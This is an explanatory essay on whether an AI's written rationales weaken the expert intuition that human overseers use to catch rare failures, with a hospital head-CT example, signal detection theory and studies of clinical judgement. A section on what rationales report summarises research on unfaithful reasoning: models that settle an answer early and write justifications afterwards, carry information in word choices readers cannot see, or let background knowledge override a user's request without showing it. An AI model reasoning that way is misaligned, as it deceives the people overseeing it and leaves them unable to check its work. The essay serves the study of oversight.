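# Do AI explanations suppress the expert intuition that catches rare failures?

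## The question and the terms it needs

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring the system and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. One of their examples is a hospital tool that analyses head CT scans for fresh bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability, while a radiologist or emergency doctor makes the decision. Products built on large language models often show written reasons with their answers, usually in shortened form.

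Suppose the hospital's tool did the same. For one scan it answers "no bleed" and lists five steps: the image quality is adequate, the tissue contains no bright area, the fluid spaces are symmetrical, the midline has not shifted, and the skull is intact. An experienced radiologist reads the steps, looks at the scan and cannot fault any of them. The scan still looks wrong to the radiologist, in a way that none of the steps covers and that the radiologist could not describe. The question is whether reading those steps makes an experienced reviewer less likely to notice that a scan looks wrong, or less likely to act on it.

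The five steps are a rationale, meaning the reasons a model shows for its answer, in words and usually in steps. If the tool had shown only "no bleed", it would have given verdict-only advice. The radiologist's unease may be expert intuition, a judgement that comes to mind through recognition of learned patterns, without awareness of the cues behind it. It may also be tiredness, so the evidence has to count misses as well as hits. Expert intuition draws on tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot readily state. For example, most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but could not write down how they do it.

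The unease often starts with an anomaly, a case that breaks the pattern an expert expects. An anomaly can also be an absence, such as a groove on the brain's surface that should be visible but isn't. An override is the radiologist's rejection of the tool's answer. Overreliance is accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong, and automation bias is the broader tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

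The EU's AI Act uses much of this vocabulary. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and "disregard, override or reverse" it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 treats interpreting the output and detecting anomalies as parts of the same job. If rationales suppress expert intuition, a rationale meant to help overseers with the first would make them worse at the second.

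### What a rationale reports

The five steps may not show how the tool arrived at "no bleed". Researchers call a rationale faithful when it matches the computation that produced the answer, and Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can fail to match. A model can fix its answer early and write a plausible justification afterwards. It can need to write in order to compute, even though the words do not describe the computation. It can also carry information in word choices and orderings that a human reader will not see. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning when it audits its own models, though less in the more powerful ones, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra suggests its reasoning is less faithful in some scenarios than that of a previous-generation model.

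In much of the older evidence, the experimenter plants a hint in the question and checks whether it appears in the written reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports cases found without planted hints. In one, a model's background knowledge overrode a user's explicit request, and the written reasoning gave no sign of it. This is uncomfortably close to the radiologist's position, since what mattered appears in none of the written steps.

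In the most detailed study of timing, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues ran nine open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download and inspect) on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each written step, they read from the model's internal state how much probability it gave to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed once this passed 0.3. They then checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The internal state and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of roughly 168,000 mismatches, 58.0% were steps where the text kept deliberating after the internal answer had nearly stopped changing. Replacing the words of those steps barely changed final accuracy (a difference of −0.002), while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

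These figures measure when the answer formed, and a step written late can still give a true and relevant reason for it. Agreement also varied widely with the task. One model reached 91.4% on a set of logic problems, and another reached 4.4% on a set of planning problems. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026. Li and colleagues conclude only that nobody should assume the text shows step by step when the answer was formed. They do not call long reasoning empty, and they point to harder tasks on which the internal answer does shift midway.

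Nor do the words reliably reveal which step did the work. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step *a*, coming after the text *s*, by what they call its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that the model, restarted from *s*, ends at the answer it originally gave, and Q(s, a) is the same probability after step *a* is added. Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities by restarting the model 50 times at every step. In one geometry problem, the model produced two self-checks in nearly the same words. The first, a general remark about rechecking the set-up, did not change the probability. The second, about the coordinates of point A, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. The language models they used as judges could only partly identify steps like the second. Human readers seem to have a similar difficulty.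 In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), presenting the reasoning in a structured form helped participants see where it changed direction, but not which steps mattered.

So a radiologist who finds no fault in the five steps has checked an argument, but still doesn't know whether the tool took account of everything in the scan. A region that it ignored will not appear in the list. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) identifies the danger as perceived faithfulness, which leads people to trust a model as a partner in a decision without good reason.

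Still, an explanation's faithfulness doesn't determine whether it suppresses intuition. A perfectly accurate rationale could draw the radiologist's attention away from the scan, and a mistake in an inaccurate one could help the radiologist notice the error.

### Three claims

The worry that rationales suppress expert intuition bundles together three claims, which separate evidence can support or sink:

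- The detection claim: some experts detect failures through cues they cannot state.
- The suppression claim: reading a rationale lowers that detection.
- The net-loss claim: the loss outweighs what the rationale helps them catch.

A story from the psychologist Gary Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998), reproduced in the course notes *Expertise*, illustrates the detection claim. A fire lieutenant and his crew spray water on a fire inside a house, and the water has less effect than it should. He has no clear clue that anything is wrong, but he feels uneasy and orders everyone out. The floor where they had been standing then collapses. The story is incomplete as evidence because nobody counted how often a lieutenant felt uneasy and the floor held. A proper test needs both the catch rate, which is the share of real failures that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share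 of sound outputs that a reviewer flags by mistake. It also has to establish that the expert could not name the cue. Even then, the answer will differ between fields, because the value of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and how much chance the person has had to learn it, according to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009).

Suppression is a change, so testing for it requires comparing similar experts on similar cases, with and without the AI's explanations. If experts catch fewer failures with explanations, they may be noticing less, or they may notice as much as before but want more evidence before speaking up. Both would count as suppression, but they would need different remedies.

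The decision whether to show rationales at all depends on the net-loss claim, which does not follow from the other two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch of outputs contains ten failures. Six leave a visible flaw in the written steps, and four show only in the scan, as a look that the expert cannot describe. With the bare verdict, a reviewer catches two of the six and three of the four, for a total of five. With the rationale, the reviewer catches five of the six but only one of the four, for a total of six. The rationale suppresses intuition in this example, but the reviewer still catches more failures overall. If instead four failures leave a flaw in the steps and six do not, the same rates give about 5.8 catches with the bare verdict and 4.8 with the rationale. The balance therefore depends on the mix of failures, which few organisations know in advance. It also depends on how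 much harm each kind does and how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

### Verbalising, deliberating and being given reasons

Experiments that seem to bear on suppression use quite different interventions, which are easy to confuse. Some make experts verbalise their own impression before deciding, so the radiologist would have to describe the scan or put the unease into words. Others make experts deliberate, by imposing a delay or asking them to think again. Others give experts someone else's reasons, as a rationale does.

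Only the giving of reasons is the oversight case. A radiologist who reads five steps has not had to describe anything and has not necessarily thought for longer. What has changed is that an outside argument for a particular conclusion now sits next to the scan. Verbalising might distort a perception that the expert already has, and deliberating adds time without adding content. A harmful effect of either would make the suppression claim more plausible, but it would not establish it. (Real procedures can mix them. A hospital that demands a written ground for every override makes its reviewers verbalise as well.)

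*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily the effects of explanations and of thinking aloud can be mixed. Its 26 participants guessed people's incomes or professions, first alone and then with an AI prediction and an explanation of it. They had to think aloud only in the AI phase. Explanations that weighted or highlighted individual features of a case did not improve decisions and increased overreliance. But participants started reading explanations and thinking aloud at the same time, and the researchers note that thinking aloud may have made people more engaged than usual. Extra deliberation helped in earlier work they cite, where design features that slow people down, known as cognitive forcing, led to better-judged reliance on AI explanations.

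The study also uses "intuition" more broadly than the definition of expert intuition, to include any belief or rule of thumb that people bring to a decision, such as one participant's view that truck drivers earn good money. The participants were mostly software engineers, data scientists and researchers, so the study provides little evidence about pattern recognition built up over years of practice.

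### Compared with what

A reviewer can work with no AI, with verdict-only advice, or with a verdict plus a rationale. Comparing verdict-only advice with no AI shows the effect of the advice. The suppression claim depends on the effect of adding a rationale, which requires comparing the verdict plus rationale with the verdict alone. Chen, Liao and colleagues had no verdict-only condition, so the overreliance they observed could come from the verdict, the rationale or both.

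*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. It compared all three conditions: no AI, AI recommendations alone, and AI recommendations with written rationales. Both groups with AI outperformed the evaluators who worked alone. Adding rationales did not improve quality over recommendations alone, but it made evaluators comply more. Without the recommendation-only group, the rationales would have looked like the cause of the improvement.

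Leaving out a group that sees only the AI's verdict can also hide a harm. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 online participants act as hiring managers, and halfway through gave them a piece of information about each candidate that the AI lacked. Accuracy then rose in every group, by 18.2% among those who saw only the verdict and by 15.0% among those who also saw extensive reasoning. Without the verdict-only group for comparison, the people who read the reasoning would seem to have used their extra knowledge well. The participants were not experts, and the extra knowledge was a score on a screen, so the result concerns information that people could easily have put into words.

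*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers trusted a model more when they agreed with its verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed, and that higher trust was associated with fewer detected errors. This shows that people miss errors in rationales, but because no group saw the verdict alone, it cannot show that people would have caught more errors without the rationales.

Some designs go beyond the three conditions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends adding a system that sometimes defers to the person or asks for more information. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) included a group that saw the evidence for and against each option but no recommendation. This lets researchers ask whether reasons do harm by themselves or only when they support a recommendation already shown.

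## When expert intuition can be trusted

The detection claim sounds plausible for a fire lieutenant but much less so for a trader who senses that a share is about to rise. Kahneman and Klein, who came from opposing schools of psychology, set out to explain the difference.

Klein belongs to naturalistic decision making, a school that studies experienced people at work. It grew out of research on chess masters, who find promising moves quickly because they can recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Klein's team expected fire commanders to compare two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. The expert recognises a situation as typical, thinks of one action and tests it by imagining how it would play out. If the action fails the test, the expert adjusts it or tries the next most plausible one.

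Daniel Kahneman's school, heuristics and biases, compares people's judgements with formal rules and mostly finds errors. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt certain after learning this, an experience he named the illusion of validity.

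Klein's and Kahneman's schools disagreed partly about how to judge experts. Klein's compares a professional with the best people in the field, while Kahneman's compares the professional with a model that makes the best possible use of the same information. An experienced clinician can easily outperform novices and still do worse than the model. Someone who reviews AI output has to meet Kahneman's harder standard, because the review is only useful if it adds to what the AI already got right.

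### Recognition and its two conditions

Both men accept the definition of intuition given by Herbert Simon, one of the researchers behind the chess work. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, which supplies the answer. Simon called intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A nurse recognizes that a baby is gravely ill much as a child recognizes that an animal is a dog.

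If intuition is recognition, there must be something to recognise, and the expert must have had a chance to learn it. The first condition is a valid environment, meaning one where observable cues are stably related to outcomes. The cues must be identifiable in principle, even if the expert can't name them. Kahneman and Klein consider medicine and firefighting fairly valid environments, but put validity close to zero for predicting the price of a single share or politics a decade ahead. A valid environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, good bets can lose, but skill improves results over time.

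The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn, which means long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Even then, some people learn faster than others.

Conditions can differ between tasks within one job. The psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations whose experienced members performed well and occupations whose experienced members did not, and nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for instance, may be good with hard figures such as money owed to a firm and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. It also leads to overconfidence, because neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily see where the skill ends.

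Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. A New York physician in the early twentieth century was known for feeling patients' tongues and predicting typhoid before symptoms appeared. He was invariably right, because he was spreading the disease from one patient to the next with his unwashed hands. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the story to introduce "wicked" environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing, as opposed to "kind" ones, where it is accurate and plentiful.

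Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) later made the idea more precise in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. They separate the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which the person applies the lesson, and call an environment kind when the two match. Their example is a personnel manager who selects staff with a test. The manager never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, so part of the evidence is missing. The pool of applicants may change without the manager's knowledge. New staff may also get special mentoring, which makes the test look better than it is. These mismatches are systematic, so more of the same experience may not correct them.

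### Why confidence doesn't settle it

A wrong intuition can come to mind as quickly and effortlessly as a right one, and according to Kahneman and Klein, people can't tell the two apart by how they feel. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Confidence often depends on the internal consistency of the evidence, regardless of its quality, so flimsy but repetitive evidence tends to make people overconfident. In a joint interview with McKinsey, Kahneman said that people who can build a simple, coherent story feel confident however poorly grounded it is.

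Kahneman and Klein reconcile this with the praise for experts who sense that something is off. Experts can notice anomalies in a situation because they know what is typical. Judging whether their own intuition is sound would require a similar skill for examining where the judgement came from, which even experts don't appear to have.

A radiologist whose AI tool answered "no bleed" may well be right that the scan looks wrong, but how strongly the radiologist feels this is poor evidence either way. A better guide is how many scans of this kind they have read and how often they later learned the correct diagnosis.

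### The case for the formula

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical rules. The rules did at least as well in almost every study. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a typical example from 1943, in which college counsellors predicted students' grades. The counsellors had school marks, an aptitude score, further test results, an eight-page personal record and an interview. An equation that used only the school marks and aptitude score was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

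*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the fullest count, covering 136 studies of health and human behaviour. By Kahneman and Klein's tally, 63 studies favoured the mechanical method, 65 showed no difference and 8 favoured the clinicians. On average the mechanical method was about 10% more accurate. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the mechanical method used, and more. Grove and Meehl report that clinicians' experience made little or no difference to how well they did against the mechanical method. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no obvious feature in common. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

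Much of the formula's advantage comes from consistency. In one study, 29 clinicians classified patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality test profiles, and a researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. The models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because a model gives the same answer to the same profile every time.

Kahneman and Klein limit the clear advantage of algorithms to two situations, when cues are weak and when the environment is so predictable that people fail mainly through lapses of attention. The tasks in the 136 studies were mostly noisy or very complex, and the formulas were often wrong too. No study showed clinicians overlooking a highly valid cue that the formula used. Kahneman and Klein also say that a good algorithm needs, among other things, an adequate list of variables, a body of similar cases and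 conditions that are unlikely to change. A new kind of failure meets few of those requirements, so the studies don't show whether an expert or an algorithm would notice it first.

### Broken legs

Meehl described the best-known exception. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. No sensible person would stick with the equation, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to have included. Each such fact is rare, but there may be enough different ones that together they affect a good number of cases.

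This is the strongest argument for keeping a human reviewer at all, and Grove and Meehl answer it with arithmetic. Take yes-or-no predictions. Where clinician and formula agree, they are right or wrong together. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share *q* of cases, and the clinician is right in a share *h* of those, then

clinician's accuracy − formula's accuracy = q(2h − 1)

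Overriding a formula improves accuracy only when more than half of the overrides are right. Clinicians rarely beat the formula overall, so their overrides usually can't meet that standard. People see too many "broken legs", or cases that seem to be exceptions to the formula, because they remember when an override would have corrected an error and forget when it would have spoiled a correct prediction.

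Grove and Meehl also explain why the cinema example is so persuasive. Anyone can check that the cast is there, and everyone knows that a cast makes a trip to the cinema unlikely. In most overrides, both the fact and its link to the outcome are doubtful. Unease that an expert cannot put into words is an even weaker reason for an override by this test, because there is no stated fact to check.

But Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in this argument. In many disagreements, the clinician has no special fact and has simply weighed the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. These cases could outnumber sound broken-leg overrides and make them hard to notice, and talking clinicians out of the sound ones would make matters worse. Grove and Meehl recommend a high threshold for overriding, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the question.

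The arithmetic also gives a missed failure and a false alarm equal weight, which matters a lot when failures are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 AI outputs contain five failures. Accepting them all is 99.5% accurate. A reviewer who overrides 20 outputs and is right about four of them has *h* = 0.2, and accuracy drops to 98.3%. This is a bad reviewer by Grove and Meehl's measure, but a hospital might be very happy to accept 16 false alarms to catch four of the five failures.

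Two more recent studies looked at overrides in real work, and their results differ. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large US city who saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look unskilled. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random.

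The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode it about as often, in similar cases. Angelova and colleagues attribute the difference to information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. These findings support the broken-leg idea for a minority of professionals, but they don't show that those professionals relied on tacit knowledge, since the judges could name the factors they used.

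*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff screening calls to a child maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk-scoring tool when the score they saw was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff therefore had some way of telling bad scores from good ones, though this doesn't show that they made better decisions than the tool overall.

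### Reviewers of AI output

The first of the two conditions may well hold for people who check AI output. A brain bleed leaves traces in the scan whether or not an AI tool has read it, and a radiologist can learn to recognize them. But knowing where a particular tool goes wrong is a separate skill, and a reviewer who reads scans well may have almost none of it. This is another case of fractionated expertise, and it is easy to overlook because the same person does both tasks at the same screen.

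The second condition is the bigger problem, because reviewers rarely get rapid and unequivocal feedback on failures. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 outputs a day for 220 days a year, and one output in a thousand is a failure. The reviewer then sees 11 failures a year and, at a catch rate of one half, catches and learns from five or six of them. The rest pass as sound unless the harm surfaces and somebody traces it back to the reviewer, perhaps months later.

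Missed failures leave reviewers with fewer cases to learn from and also bias what they learn. Reviewers catch the failures with cues they already notice, so experience keeps confirming that those are the cues to look for. They are like the personnel manager who never sees the rejected applicants perform. False alarms may also go unnoticed, because if colleagues redo a flagged output and the new version works, nobody may check whether the original was faulty. A reviewer's confidence can therefore grow for years while these errors remain uncorrected.

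A model update may remove old failures and introduce new ones, and a reviewer who learned on the old version may not know it happened. Kahneman and Klein give a similar example of experienced firefighters in a burning skyscraper who had never dealt with structural supports that had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately creating kind environments, for example by letting people experience simulated outcomes. In their own experiments, this made people's probability judgements quite accurate. For reviewers, the equivalent would be practice on planted failures that can be revealed straight away.

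### Learning the normal instead

However, experts may not need many examples of failure, because they can detect departures from the normal cases they see every day. Kahneman and Klein lend this idea some support. They count the ability to recognise a situation as anomalous among the signs of authentic expertise, and mention physicians who realise that a case fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search. Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, adds that intuition requires enough repetition for the expert to form patterns and prototypes, but the repetition needn't be exact. A radiologist who has read 20,000 unremarkable head scans has had enough repetition, even if they have seen very few of this tool's mistakes.

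The reply is right that experts can notice unusual outputs, but an unusual output is not necessarily wrong. Suppose one output in a thousand is a failure, and that 80% of failures and 5% of sound outputs seem odd to the expert. In a batch of 1,000, about 50 sound outputs will seem odd, compared with an average of 0.8 failures, so fewer than 2% of the outputs that seem odd will be failures. To do better, the expert has to learn which kinds of oddness matter, and that still requires feedback on failures. A 2% chance of failure may be worth a second look if the check is quick, but it is far too low to justify an automatic override.

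Whether expert intuition can be trusted also depends on where the expert's sense of what is normal comes from. A radiologist compares a scan with other scans, and software updates don't change human anatomy. A lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts without going back to the underlying deal is comparing each draft with earlier drafts by the same system. The lawyer's sense of what is normal can shift with each update, and it already includes any failures the lawyer has let through. A failure that looks like an ordinary draft won't stand out. The reply therefore works best for reviewers who examine the underlying facts as well as the AI's account of them.

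### What is still in dispute

Kahneman and Klein still disagreed on some points, despite subtitling their paper "A Failure to Disagree". They had different hunches about how often professionals' intuitions are unskilled. When organisations resist algorithms, Kahneman tends to see the resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein tends to see it as a reason to be sceptical of formal methods.

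In the McKinsey interview, Kahneman is less willing than Klein to trust an expert's intuition about a unique problem. Klein likes checklists for repetitive tasks in valid environments, such as a pilot's preparations for take-off, but doubts them in ambiguous ones, where it takes expertise to judge whether an item applies. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most in ambiguous situations, to curb overconfidence. Both favor the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and lists the reasons. Klein also says that people should never simply act on a gut feeling, but should treat it as a data point and then examine it.

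Kahneman and Klein also differ on when to use intuition. Kahneman advises postponing it until the information is in, while Klein worries that techniques for avoiding error can get in the way of insight. A reviewer following Kahneman's advice might read the AI's rationale before forming a view. But Kahneman also wants people to write down their conclusions before they hear anyone else's, because the first opinion shared influences the others. Which advice applies depends on whether a rationale counts as information about the case or as another party's opinion of it, and it is usually some of both.

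In the 2015 article, Klein still accepts that intuition requires repeated experience and reliable feedback. But he complains that Kahneman's school relies mainly on inexperienced participants and cares more about reducing errors than about gaining insights. The first complaint is only partly fair, because Kahneman's first study with Amos Tversky tested expert statisticians, including two textbook authors, and found that their intuitions about sample size were poor.

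Another objection, from Luchins (2012) in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, is that the studies comparing clinicians with formulas examined single, discrete decisions in the laboratory, away from the clinical context. The bail study partly answers this objection, because its judges were deciding real cases. But they too were answering a set question about a defined outcome. Neither the 136 studies nor the bail study measured the different task of noticing a problem that nobody has asked about.

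Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are also not enough to tell which reviewers have skilled intuition. The bail judges worked in the same city with the same algorithm and had similar years of experience, yet a tenth of them improved on the algorithm and most did no better than chance when they overrode it. The conditions can rule out skilled intuition where the environment offers nothing to learn. Where there is something to learn, only a record of a reviewer's hits, misses and false alarms will show whether that reviewer has learned it.

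## How a written rationale could suppress detection

A radiologist who misses a bleed after reading the tool's five steps may have noticed less, or may have wanted more evidence before speaking up. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence, can help separate these two possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study how well people catch AI systems' errors.

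### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Failures give more of it on average than sound outputs do, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer picks a cut-off and flags everything above it. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between them. If both kinds of output follow bell curves of the same width, researchers can calculate both quantities from two observed rates:

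d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A higher c means the reviewer wants more evidence before flagging. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard methods.

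Suppose a hypothetical batch of 10,000 outputs contains 10 failures, and the reviewer has a d' of 2 and flags 5% of the sound outputs. Then z(catch rate) is 2 − 1.64 = 0.36, so the catch rate is about 64%. The reviewer catches about 6.4 failures and raises about 500 false alarms. The other two rows of the table show what might happen once the reviewer reads rationales.

| | d' | False alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms |
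|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.0 | 5% | 6.4 | 500 |
| Only the criterion rises | 2.0 | 1% | 3.7 | 100 |
| Sensitivity falls | 1.5 | 5% | 4.4 | 500 |

The reviewer who catches only 3.7 failures can still tell failures from sound outputs as well as before, so a lower catch rate doesn't prove that the reviewer has lost any intuition. If a manager tells this reviewer to flag more, both the 6.4 catches and the 500 false alarms return. But the reviewer whose d' has fallen to 1.5 would have to raise about 1,260 false alarms to catch 6.4 failures again.

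A stricter criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% catches 2.7 more failures but adds 400 false alarms, or about 150 for each extra failure caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a false alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes overreliance as a criterion that is wrong for the stakes, and warns that a test which scores only catches will reward people for being suspicious of everything.

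In real data, a catch rate alone can overstate how well people detect bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten sets of decisions that people made with AI advice, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI wrongly contradicted a person's first judgement, the person stuck to that judgement 80% of the time. But people also stuck to it 66% of the time when the AI was right, so they rejected most advice that contradicted them, whether it was good or bad. If each refusal counts as a flag, those two rates give a d' of only about 0.4, which means people could barely tell good advice from bad.

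### The rationale as a frame

A rationale could lower the catch rate in at least five ways. The most general comes from Klein's work on how people make sense of a situation. *Data-Frame Theory*, a page on Klein's website, defines sensemaking as "fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data". A frame is a story, map or script that accounts for what a person has noticed so far and guides what they look for next.

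Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) developed the account in *FOCUS* through interviews and experiments with US Army officers. They describe six things people do with frames: look for one, elaborate it, question it, preserve it by explaining awkward facts away, compare it with rivals, and replace it. The first one or two important facts act as anchors that influence which frame a person adopts. The frame then influences which later facts the person seeks out and how the person interprets them.

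A rationale that the radiologist reads first could supply those anchors. After reading "the fluid spaces are symmetrical" and "the midline has not shifted", the radiologist would see the scan as normal and explain away a faintly missing groove, perhaps by the patient's age or the angle of the head. Absences should be especially easy to miss, because people notice that something is missing only if they expected it, and the frame shapes what they expect.

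If this account is right, the damage should be smaller when the radiologist studies the scan before reading the AI's output. It should also be worst for faint cues, since a large bright patch would lead the radiologist to abandon the frame. But the verdict "no bleed" supplies a frame even without a rationale, so the suppression claim also assumes that five supporting steps make the frame harder to abandon than the verdict alone does.

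Experience offers some protection against accepting an obvious explanation, but it is far from reliable. In one experiment, Sieck and colleagues had 60 people read about a bus that took Serb students to college in Kosovo. US forces withdrew its armed escort in stages, and the number of riders fell from between 60 and 80 a day to 10. The obvious explanation was that the students felt unsafe. Only 4% of trainee officers asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 23% of officers with field experience and two of the four whom colleagues had named as experts. The students' mothers were in fact keeping them off the bus, and experienced officers were no more likely than the others to guess this.

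### Attention and step-by-step reading

A simpler possibility is that people look where the rationale directs them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of a prototype that gives advice on nurses' shifts. When the advice came with explanations, participants spent more time looking at the explanations and less at the shift plan. This mechanism requires such a shift of attention away from the case. Participants felt no more confident and accepted as many suggestions as before, but that number doesn't show whether they accepted the right ones.

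If attention is the problem, the harm should depend on where the failure is. The step "the skull is intact" draws the radiologist's attention to the skull, so they should be more likely to catch a fracture there and to miss a problem in a region that no step mentions. A frame could instead change how the radiologist interprets a region even while looking straight at it.

A reviewer could also look at every part of a case and still miss the pattern. Expert intuition responds to a case as a whole, whereas a list of steps invites the reviewer to check one claim at a time. Every claim can be true of a scan whose features don't belong together. The closest laboratory effect is verbal overshadowing, in which people recognise something less well after describing it, but a reviewer reads the AI's description instead of producing one. If step-by-step reading causes these misses, reviewers should overlook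 odd combinations of individually normal features but still catch failures that show in a single feature.

A format that leaves the case whole should also do less harm, and a result from Chen, Liao and colleagues is consistent with this. Besides explanations that weighted individual features, they tested explanations that showed two similar past cases with the AI's predictions and the correct answers. With these examples, participants relied less on wrong predictions and did better than either people or the AI alone. The researchers suggest that examples interfere less with how people naturally form intuitions. However, the examples also showed participants how two similar cases had turned out and where the AI had gone wrong, so the format may not account for all of the improvement. The comparison was also exploratory.

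### Confidence and the missing reason

The remaining two mechanisms leave the expert's ability to spot problems intact. In one, a coherent rationale makes the expert more confident in the verdict, so they need more evidence before flagging it.

There is good evidence that explanations raise confidence. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) reports five experiments in which people read claims with or without an explanation. Explanations made people more confident in the claims and changed how reliable they thought the explainer was. In one experiment, an explanation had a greater effect when the explainer's reliability was low. If the same holds for AI tools, a rationale would sway reviewers most when they had reason to doubt the tool.

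*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

One explanation for the effect is that following an argument means provisionally accepting its conclusion. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of experiments in which people had to explain or imagine a possibility, argues that they temporarily treat it as true. They then picture the problem, weigh the evidence and search for more in ways that favor that possibility over the alternatives. The people in those experiments produced the explanations themselves, and a radiologist who skims a five-step rationale may do much less of this. If the paper is right, confidence and framing are hard to separate, because treating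 the verdict as true would affect both what the reviewer notices and how much evidence the reviewer demands.

Benk and Miller (2026) measured sensitivity and criterion directly in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than that of people without AI when they saw only a recommendation, and 0.34 lower when they also saw an explanation and uncertainty cues. People who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation had roughly the same criterion as those without AI.

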